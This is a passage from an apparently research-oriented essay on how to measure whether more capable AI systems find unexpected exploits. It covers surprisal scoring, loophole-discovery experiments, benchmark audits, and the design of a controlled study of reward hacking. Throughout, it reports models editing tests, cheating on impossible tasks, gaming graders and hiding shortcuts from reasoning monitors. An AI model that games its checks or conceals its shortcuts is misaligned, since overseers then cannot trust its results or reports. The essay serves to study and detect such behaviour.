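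Comparing shares across different problems would not settle the question either, because harder problems may require new methods more often. A fair test needs problems that both the weaker and the stronger system can solve, and the weaker models solved none of those on Bloom's list. Games allow such a test, because a weak program and a strong one can both choose a move in the same position. AlphaGo Zero's training record therefore supports the claim about novelty more directly than any of the proofs do, though only for one game with fixed rules and a program that practised against itself millions of times.

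## Measuring whether a strategy was unexpected

One of AlphaGo's networks assigned move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Most claims that an AI system did something unexpected lack such a number and are based only on someone's memory of being surprised. Researchers can get comparable numbers for other tasks by asking observers for forecasts before the runs.

### Scoring a forecast

Each observer lists the strategies a system might use on a task, adds an entry for any other strategy, and assigns the entries probabilities that add up to 1. If the system then uses a strategy the observer gave probability *p*, the surprisal is −log₂ *p* bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. The table shows scores for a hypothetical forecast on a programming task.

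| Strategy | Probability | Surprisal if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem as intended | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Copy the expected answers | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Edit the tests | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Interfere with the timer | 7/64 | 3.2 bits |
| Anything else | 1/64 | 6 bits |

The last entry covers all unlisted strategies together, so any particular one of them would have a surprisal of at least 6 bits. An observer who leaves this entry out gives unlisted strategies a probability of zero, which makes their surprisal infinite. Adding entries to the list doesn't help, because the same total probability is divided among more of them. Observers minimize their expected surprisal by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Move 37 had a surprisal of about 13.3 bits.

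One high score proves little, because something with a 1/64 chance should happen about once in 64 runs. If the forecast in the table is accurate, the system should use an unlisted strategy in about 16 of 1,000 runs. If it does so in 100 of those runs, the observer badly underestimated how often this would happen.

Scores also depend on the level of description and on the observer's skill. Yudkowsky, for example, made identical forecasts for Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the same observers forecast the same tasks at the same level of description.

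Observers have to commit to their forecasts in advance because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand (hindsight bias). The opposite mistake is also possible, since a designer who never considered how a system might misbehave may be surprised by an exploit they would have listed within a minute if asked. People judging afterwards can also change how specific a forecast needed to be. An attack on the timer counts as foreseen if the designers only had to expect "some kind of cheating", but not if they had to name the timer.

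### Random behaviour is surprising too

A system that picks at random among 64 strategies scores 6 bits on every run, even when the observer knows exactly how it works. In general,

average surprisal = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*),

where *p* stands for the system's real probabilities and *q* for the observer's forecast. The entropy *H* measures the system's own randomness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and it is the only part that better forecasting can reduce.

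Suppose a second system always uses the same strategy, and the observer gave that strategy a probability of 1/64. It also scores 6 bits, but all of them come from *D*, whereas the random system's come from *H*. Only the second system did something that the observer could have foreseen but didn't. Researchers can tell the two apart by running each system many times on the same task.

Even a large *D* doesn't show that a strategy worked. A program that types random commands will keep surprising anyone who expects sensible ones, but it will complete almost no tasks. A strategy supports the claim that capable systems find better approaches than people foresee only if it achieves the goal and has a high surprisal. It should also work when someone repeats it, since a random system will occasionally succeed by chance.

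Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) deal with randomness differently in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind. They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a game-playing program, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

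- **Novelty:** a harder artifact to predict always lies further ahead. For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

- **Learnability:** seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction, so E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

"Novelty" here means growing unpredictability to an observer, not distance from a reference set, so it is closer to what makes a strategy unanticipated than to the novelty scores researchers give programs and research ideas.

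A television showing random noise fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that all patterns are equally likely, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it can stay novel, but it fails the second condition because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts. It played moves that professionals would rarely have chosen, people improved their results against it by studying its play, and it kept discovering ways to beat them.

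Testing learnability can help show whether surprising behaviour follows a pattern, which surprisal alone can't measure. Observers could study half of a system's runs and then forecast the other half. If their surprisal falls, the surprises followed a pattern. If it doesn't, the behaviour may be random, or the pattern may be too hard for those observers to learn. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a mouse could learn nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student could learn a lot, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them.

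The definition doesn't require the artifacts to be good, since a system that keeps making the same mistake is easy to learn. It does require endless novelty, which no finite study can confirm. Hughes and colleagues therefore allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a huge variety of simulated tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

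### How well people predict AI behaviour

Most prediction studies are about whether a model will answer correctly, not which strategy it will use. Two studies from 2024 suggested that the correctness of more capable models' answers could be harder to predict.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate these judgements and used it to estimate how much confidence people would have in eight models.

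The researchers scored this confidence with either a light or a heavy penalty for trusting wrong answers. With a light penalty, suited to someone who relies on a model when it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca 7B the worst (0.466). With a heavy penalty, suited to someone who needs 99% certainty, GPT-4 had the worst score (0.379) and Alpaca 7B the best (0.392). People had apparently concluded too much from GPT-4's successes.

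But the reversal is small. With the heavy penalty, the scores depend almost entirely on wrong answers, and they imply that both models had an average confidence of a little over 60% in those answers. BERT was also an imperfect substitute for people. Given one case in which a person changed their estimate and one in which they didn't, it correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time.

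*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The five sets of tasks ranged from addition to graduate-level science, with 15 wordings of each prompt. In one survey, people estimated how hard the questions were, and in another they judged whether the models' answers were correct.

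Models failed more often on questions that people considered hard, so people could predict failure to some extent. But the models made errors at every level of difficulty. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The newer models also tended to give plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided answering, and people often accepted those answers as correct. Rewording a question changed the answers of instruction-trained models less, which made them more predictable in that respect.

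Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 was the strongest model in either and Zhou and colleagues left out models with sophisticated reasoning techniques. More recently, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found instead that highly capable models were much easier to predict than less capable ones. It fitted a statistical model to some of a language model's probability judgements and decisions, then used the fitted model to predict others. For highly capable models, the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in actions across three domains. A system that acts consistently on its beliefs is easier for an observer to predict. In the main test, though, the observer was predicting a kind of decision it had already seen examples of, which is easier than foreseeing a new kind of strategy.

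Results also depend on who makes the prediction. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to predict a model's behaviour from a single record of its reasoning, such as how likely it was to give the same answer if run again. The forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same records without special training, and used an estimated less than one ten-thousandth as much computing. The models they predicted were small, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Still, behaviour that surprises a capable general-purpose model may not surprise a forecaster trained on the system being studied.

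People don't necessarily learn to predict a system by using it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants who had read a chatbot's instructions predicted its behaviour poorly, and their error grew after they talked to it for ten minutes. Their predictions improved when they could see a display of the model's internal activity. A system can therefore seem unlearnable to some observers because they lack information that others have.

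Asking the system what it will do is not a good substitute for asking observers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their own behaviour with their answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The general answers predicted a model's behaviour just as well as its own forecasts did. Other models' forecasts about themselves predicted that behaviour better than the model's own forecasts, scoring 0.35 against 0.24 on the study's scale. For harmful behaviours, models also predicted lower rates for themselves than for a generic agent.

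### Inconsistent errors and consistent ones

A capable system might also become harder to predict because its mistakes vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and close to 1 for a model whose mistakes are scattered.

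The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually running each question at least 30 times. Errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even among attempts at the same question. But deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for most of them. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is struggling, not the cause of its incoherence.

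Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Error-incoherence | 25% | 50% |

Although the larger model's variance has halved, its incoherence is twice as high because its bias has fallen faster. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they trained models of increasing size to imitate an optimisation procedure.

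Variation between runs adds to the entropy in the surprisal formula, so observers can't remove the surprise it causes by forecasting better. If systems take on longer tasks and their errors become more scattered, they could surprise people more often without becoming more inventive.

Exploits, however, can be consistent. In one METR task, o3 cheated in all 21 runs, so an observer who had not anticipated the exploit could have predicted it after a few runs. In this framework, a reliable exploit counts as bias. Hägele and colleagues believe the stated objectives of their own tasks had no important mistakes, so their results are weak evidence about whether capable systems will game their objectives. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink.

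### Loopholes withheld from the model

Researchers can compare a system's strategies with a list it hasn't seen, instead of asking for probabilities. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) did this with 32 real sets of laws and other rules, on subjects such as drug patents and airline tickets, that people had exploited and institutions had later amended. They removed the amendments and kept them as a hidden list of known loopholes.

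A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the original rules and the scoring criteria and wrote plans to score as highly as possible. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated each plan's consequences and scored them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the plans that did well. After each round, the system added a rule banning each successful exploit. Plans that broke a ban earned nothing, so Qwen had to keep finding alternatives.

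The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the hidden loopholes, averaged across the 32 sets of rules. However, the model without this training found 53.75% when it generated the same number of plans, so most of the success didn't depend on the training. The loopholes were also publicly documented, so the model may have read about some of them before the experiment.

Liu and colleagues built another 20 sets of rules with planted loopholes and rewrote them for fictional worlds, where memory of real cases should help less. The trained model found 52.1% of those loopholes, compared with 60.6% for the untrained model's plans. A model can therefore find many loopholes in unfamiliar settings, but the advantage from training on the real rules did not carry over to this test.

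On the real rules, 12.8% of the trained model's distinct strategies matched nothing on the hidden list. Some may be new loopholes, but others may not work, and Liu and colleagues say they need separate feasibility checks. Absence from the list also doesn't establish H-novelty. With the drug-patent rules, the model's early exploits led to bans resembling reforms that the United States adopted in 2003 and 2013, while later ones led to restrictions that were still proposals in 2026. The later exploits went beyond the enacted reforms, but not beyond what the people drafting the proposals had thought of.

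The matching also depends on how broadly strategies are described. Gemini 3 Flash matched strategies to amendments, and its judgments agreed with people's on 93 of 100 pairs. But one airline plan matched nine of ten amendments because it combined several tricks, such as buying a ticket to a further city and getting off at the stopover. A model can therefore recover a high share of loopholes without finding many separate strategies. When the researchers extended training on five sets of rules from 10 rounds to 100, the model kept adding loopholes, but later plans often reused the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the latest ban.

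The study provides little evidence that the share of loopholes a model recovers depends on its capability. Four other models recovered between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes after the same training. Qwen3.5 recovered 51.9% with 4 billion parameters and 51.6% with 9 billion. Liu and colleagues don't claim any general effect of scale.

Checking a system's strategies against a hidden list of amendments shows whether it can find what rule-makers once missed. Measuring whether its strategies are unanticipated now would require a list of everything designers had foreseen before the runs. Any strategy not on that list would count as unanticipated.

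### Estimating the kinds of exploit nobody has seen

Testing also misses some kinds of exploit. Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample species, and they estimate how many they missed from the species that appear only once or twice in the sample.

Suppose testers observe 200 exploits and sort them into kinds, 12 of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next exploit is of a new kind is

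12 / 200 = 6%.

Of the 200 exploits, 12 are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199, so 6% of the exploits would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The estimate is rough at this sample size, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 1% to 11%. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes the method as a standard tool that helps most with rare items.

The 6% is the chance that the next exploit is new, not the chance that the next run contains a new exploit. In the earlier invented comparison, system B gamed its tasks in 20 of 1,000 runs, in ten different ways. If five of those ways appeared only once each, a quarter of its future exploits should be new, but only about 0.5% of its future runs should contain a new one. If each of system A's two ways appeared many times, its estimate would be zero.

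A second method, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. If the 200 exploits cover 30 kinds, with 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the estimate is

30 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 42.

At least 12 kinds have therefore probably gone unnoticed. If many kinds turned up once and few turned up twice, many others probably didn't turn up at all. A closely related formula, Chao2, uses the number of runs in which each kind appears, so it suits tests where one run can contain several exploits. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as the discovery of species, explains that Chao2 gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds. The estimate is unbiased when the rarest kinds are about equally likely to turn up.

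Testers can also estimate how many new kinds of exploit they would find by continuing. For another 100 exploits, half the original number, the Good–Toulmin estimate starts with 12 × ½ − 6 × ¼ = 4.5 new kinds, then makes smaller corrections for kinds seen three or more times. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that this method works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable after that.

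All these estimates rest on assumptions that AI tests can easily break:

- **The observations are independent.** Agents that share messages, or remember an exploit from an earlier game, will repeat it more often than independent agents would.

- **The probabilities stay the same.** Further training, new tools or a closed loophole can change which exploits a system uses. Liu and colleagues banned each exploit after it succeeded, so the number of times a kind appeared in their experiment doesn't show how common it would otherwise have been.

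- **The detector can recognise every kind.** If software detects only planted loopholes, the estimate can't include the exploits that it is unable to see.

- **The kinds are fixed and sensibly defined.** If testers describe every exploit in such detail that all 200 count as different kinds, Good–Turing gives a 100% chance that the next will be new. The version of Chao's formula for data with no kind seen twice gives a total of 20,100.

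No published work appears to apply these estimators to AI exploits. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses Good–Turing to study how often language models make up facts, a different problem. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015) comes closer, because it applies Good–Turing to the distinct solutions that an optimisation program finds. It assumes that the number of solutions is finite and that a different search method wouldn't greatly change how often each one appears. The second assumption would be risky for AI systems, since a new model may search very differently from its predecessor. Each system would therefore need its own estimate, based on how many times it used each kind of exploit.

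## Designing a study of the trend

None of the studies described so far tests all four claims on the same systems. A single study could do so by combining methods that researchers have already tried separately. The main difficulty would be varying capability while holding constant everything else that affects how systems reach their goals.

### A capability scale that exploits can't inflate

The study needs to measure each model's capability on different tasks from those used to count exploits. Suppose two models can each solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without exploits, and one of them also uses exploits to pass half of the rest. That model scores 80% and looks stronger, even though the two are equally capable.

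Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good starting point because it combines many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that model *m* scores

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b*(*C_m* − *D_b*))

on benchmark *b*, where *C_m* is the model's capability, *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_*b* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ runs from 0 to 1, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

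The formula also shows how much gaming can distort a score. If the benchmark in the example had a slope of 1 and nothing else counted, the gaming model's capability would come out 0.98 units too high. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the error would equal almost two years of progress. Using many benchmarks reduces the error, unless the model games several of them. The problem also occurs in practice, as METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating.

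The ECI includes coding and agent benchmarks that models may be able to game. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that the scores behind the index are public, so researchers can refit it without any benchmark that exposes its answers or scoring code. The ranking may not change much, because a scale based on a different mix of benchmarks in *Messier* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models.

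A single capability score still hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Some capability estimates are also much less certain than others, so *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) repeated its whole analysis with many plausible values for each model's capability. A study of exploits should do the same, because random errors in capability scores make a trend look flatter and could hide a real rise.

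### Models that differ in one way

Released models differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate a cause, so the core of the study should use models that the researchers train themselves. Four sizes of one open model, each with and without the same reasoning training, would give eight models to compare. The comparison would show the effects of size and reasoning training, and whether reasoning training matters more in larger models.

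The researchers should train each combination several times with different random seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models that differed only in their seed could fall into two separate groups, one much better at the task than the other. If exploits depend on the seed in a similar way, a study with one training run per size could show a trend that is due to chance.

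The models that academic researchers can afford to train are far weaker than the best released ones, so the study also needs to test successive models from several developers to check whether the pattern continues at higher capability. This second part would show whether the controlled result applies to the systems people use, though it can't identify causes.

### Matching difficulty

Exploits are more common when honest work is failing. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small model with another model as judge and found exploitation only on hard prompts. Advantage is roughly how far an attempt's reward exceeds the average for the same prompt, and an exploit that the judge accepted earned about 2.6 times as much of it on hard prompts as on easy ones. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that internal activity associated with a task going badly rose before models hacked, although one of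 its comparisons had only five hacking runs.

Weak models fail more often on a fixed set of tasks, which gives them more chances to cheat. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both use an exploit in 20% of the runs in which their honest work fails. If the weak model fails 80% of the time and the strong one 10%, their exploit rates will be 16% and 2%. If each model instead gets tasks that it would honestly fail half the time, both rates will be 10%, correctly reflecting that the two models respond to failure in the same way.

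Researchers can arrange this with task ladders. Each ladder is one task at several levels of difficulty, with the same loopholes at every level. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* already varies some of its games in this way. The researchers would proceed in three steps:

1. Close the loopholes and measure how often each model fails at each level.

2. Choose the level at which the model's failure rate is closest to 50%.

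3. Reopen the loopholes and begin the runs that count.

Researchers have to close the loopholes first because otherwise some of the successes in step 1 could be exploits. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, offers a way to reduce the number of trial runs. It places agents and tasks on one scale, where a task's difficulty equals the capability of an agent that passes it half the time. After placing some tasks on such a scale, researchers can estimate which level will suit a new model.

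Matched tasks test whether models respond differently to the same risk of failure, but harder levels usually take longer and so give a model more time to come across a loophole. The researchers should record how many actions came before each exploit and check whether run length explains the result. They should also give every model one identical set of tasks, to measure how much gaming people would see if they upgraded their model and kept giving it the same work.

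Impossible tasks are an extreme form of matching, because every model's honest failure rate is 100%. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a set built from real software projects, but on only 2.9% in a similar set of short problems. The honest failure rate was the same in both sets, so the difference must come from something else, such as project size or the extra tools models had in the first set. Equal failure rates are therefore not enough to make different kinds of task comparable, and the study should compare models on the same ladder.

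### Prompts, tools and budgets

Zhong and colleagues also tried four prompts on one set of impossible tasks. The loosest asked models to pass all the tests, while the strictest told them to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. All four told models not to modify the tests.

| | Loosest prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Over 85% | 1% |
| o3 | Over 85% | 33% |

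With the loosest prompt, o3 and GPT-5 both cheated on nearly everything. With the strictest prompt, o3 cheated far more often than GPT-5. A study that used only one prompt could therefore have found a large difference between the two models or hardly any, depending on the prompt. Studies should test every model with the same few prompt wordings and report the results for each wording separately.

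An instruction can also affect models in opposite directions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and added a rule about valid methods to some prompts. The rule lowered the hacking rate by about 6 percentage points on average but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by about 8.

Rules should be exact as well as identical. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, describes mistakes in CAISI's own tests. Some prompts left out rules that CAISI meant to enforce, and one banned research that a human expert would consider normal. CAISI also found that it had been running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without.

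The study should also give all models the same number of submissions, the same limits on time and tokens, and the same way to give up, because these conditions can affect how often models cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help lowered its rate on the same tasks from 54% to 9%.

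The researchers must also keep the runs in which nothing happened. In *BAITBENCH*, 99 of 178 judged runs by Kimi K2.5 produced no experiments. The model's hacking rate was 46.8% among the runs in which it engaged with the task. Counting the idle runs as honest would lower that rate to about 21%.

### Planted and natural loopholes

Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement less valid. They divide it into solution contamination, in which a model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits the automatic scoring. The definition applies whether or not the model knew it was cheating because, as NIST's *Background* explains, only the evaluator's intent matters for whether a measurement is valid.

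CAISI searched its old logs for two kinds of cheating. Cheating produced successful solutions in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Nobody had created the loopholes on purpose.

Planted loopholes are suitable for measuring the exploit rate, but they provide almost no evidence about invention because their designers anticipated them. The loopholes also need checking. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of one set of altered software tasks and 3.4% of another because the tests still passed with the original solution or with no solution. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later dropped another 54 and 66 tasks from two sets of 348 because the alterations had broken the test files.

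Natural loopholes can surprise designers, and there may be many of them. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's program scored 100% or very close to it on six of them, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last, without completing a single task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to ten benchmarks and found 219 separate flaws.

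The audit measures how much opportunity models have to cheat, rather than how often they do. The team built its program to look for flaws and let it study each benchmark's code beforehand. The program could get a nearly perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI found cheating in only a few tenths of a percent of ordinary runs on that benchmark. CAISI's figures are lower bounds, but the gap is so large that most models probably leave most of the available exploits unused.

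Finding natural loopholes also takes many trials. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) told agents to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round of testing, it confirmed that 331 tasks were exploitable. The first round alone took over 120 trials per confirmed task. Some of the remaining tasks may have loopholes that the agents missed.

The best design uses both planted and natural loopholes. Every ladder gets a planted loophole to measure the exploit rate. On some ladders, the researchers also leave natural loopholes open and review every run in full. Before the first run, they audit those tasks and seal the list of flaws they found, so any exploit missing from it counts as unanticipated. They may want to repair the most obvious flaws first, so that models don't all use the same easy exploit. Repairs by Wang and colleagues reduced the share of exploitable tasks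 from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks.

Reviewing whole runs takes a lot of work, but CAISI's experience suggests how to manage it. CAISI had several language models flag suspicious runs independently and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. The reviewing models became more reliable when they could see the intended solution. CAISI began with models that flagged too much, because people could dismiss false alarms but could not recover cases that no model had flagged.

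### Exploits that models could have read about

Once somebody publishes an exploit, later models may learn it from papers, forum posts or shared logs, so a known exploit can't count as an invention when a newer model uses it. Publication can also make newer models' range of exploits look wider, or narrower if developers use the published exploits to train models not to cheat.

The study therefore needs a dated catalogue of known exploits, based on sources such as Krakovna's list and the published benchmarks. An exploit counts as a possible invention only if it was not in the catalogue at the model's training cutoff. The researchers should also write new tasks after that date and keep them private. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, to keep the solutions out of training data.

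An extra test can help separate knowledge from skill. If a new model uses an exploit that an older model never used, researchers can give the older model a written description of the exploit and test it again. If the older model then uses the exploit as often as the new one, the new model's only advantage may have been better information. If the older model tries the exploit and fails, skill probably matters too.

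No catalogue includes everything a developer used in training, but researchers who train their own models can search the training data for similar exploits, which is another advantage of using such models.

### When detectors miss more

A falling exploit rate may mean that models cheat less, that they conceal it better, or that the study's design makes exploits harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. Matching task difficulty to capability gives stronger models harder tasks, so detectors could miss more of their exploits even if those models made no effort to hide them.

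If a detector catches a share *s* of exploits and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest runs, researchers can estimate the true rate as

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The table applies this to two invented models, with catch rates from the middle of the ranges that Zhong and colleagues found.

| | Weaker model, easier tasks | Stronger model, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Measured exploit rate | 9% | 7% |
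| Share of exploits caught | 88% | 54% |
| Honest runs wrongly flagged | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated true rate | 9.2% | 11.3% |

The measured rate falls while the estimated true rate rises. This correction requires knowing *s* for each model at each level of difficulty. The researchers can estimate it from planted loopholes and impossible tasks, where software has already identified the exploits. They hide the software's results from the monitor and count how many of the exploits it flags.

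The estimate may not apply to other kinds of exploit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a monitor that read models' reasoning caught those that used a complicated hint but missed those that used a simple one. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes cases where a model takes a shortcut but writes plausible reasoning that conceals it. Monitors should therefore check actions and final files as well as reasoning, and people should read a random sample of unflagged runs.

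*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two further checks that would suit this study. One compares a model with itself, which should show no difference. The other includes a known change to confirm that the method can detect it.

### Jumps that come from the pass mark

If Bostrom is right, a system's behaviour will change suddenly once it becomes capable enough. But a study could find such a jump even if the underlying ability improves smoothly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo explained how this had happened with language models. Researchers had reported that larger models suddenly acquired abilities such as adding four-digit numbers, but they had usually given credit only for a completely correct answer.

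If a model gets each of *L* symbols right independently with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect answer is *p^L*. The same applies to a ten-step exploit in which every step has to work.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all ten work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

If an exploit takes several steps and the chance of completing each one rises evenly, someone who counts only completed exploits might still report that they appeared suddenly near the end of the trend. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic could sometimes get it right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing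 scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities.

Other scientists replied that this did not fully rule out sudden abilities, Quanta Magazine reported. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on some tests began to improve only once a model's training error fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the two groups of models still appeared when a continuous score was used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. A jump can therefore be real, but scoring with a pass mark alone isn't enough to show that it is.

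The study should record separately whether a model noticed a loophole, planned to use it, tried to use it, and succeeded. If noticing and trying rise steadily while success jumps, the pass mark is a likely explanation for the jump. If all four jump together, the change is more likely to be real. Either way, a jump in successful exploits would matter to anyone who relies on the system, because those are the exploits that affect results.

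### Comparing models within each developer

Models from one developer share data, training methods and safety work, so they aren't independent tests of a trend. Pooling models from different developers can also give a misleading picture of the trend.

| | Capability (ECI) | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer X, first model | 120 | 6% |
| Developer X, second model | 130 | 5% |
| Developer X, third model | 140 | 4% |
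| Developer Y, first model | 140 | 12% |
| Developer Y, second model | 150 | 11% |
| Developer Y, third model | 160 | 10% |

For both developers, the exploit rate falls by one percentage point for every 10 points of capability. A line through all six models rises by 1.4 percentage points for every 10 points, because developer Y's models are both more capable and more likely to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* may show a similar effect. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the larger software tasks, but the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

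The researchers should therefore first estimate the trend within each developer's models, then check whether the trends agree across developers. The sample size for this check is the number of developers. With five developers, if capability made no difference and each developer's rate was equally likely to rise or fall, all five rates would rise in one study out of 32.

### How many runs the study needs

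Rare exploits take many runs to measure. A standard formula gives the number of runs per system needed to distinguish exploit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which reports a difference by mistake in 5% of studies where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives

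*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

| Exploit rates to distinguish | Independent runs per system |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

Published tests are often much smaller. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ran each model on 40 instances of its separate tasks. If each instance counts as one observation, a model with a true exploit rate of 1% would show no exploits in about two thirds of such tests. Many studies also don't report their uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

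The 2,300 runs must also be independent, and repeated runs on one task are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so recovering the original precision would take about nine times as many passages.

For the exploit study, suppose each model makes 20 runs on every ladder, and the correlation between runs on the same ladder is 0.1. The required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 6,700 runs on 336 ladders. More runs per ladder can't make up for too few ladders. With 100 ladders and the same correlation, even unlimited runs would give no more information than 1,000 independent runs.

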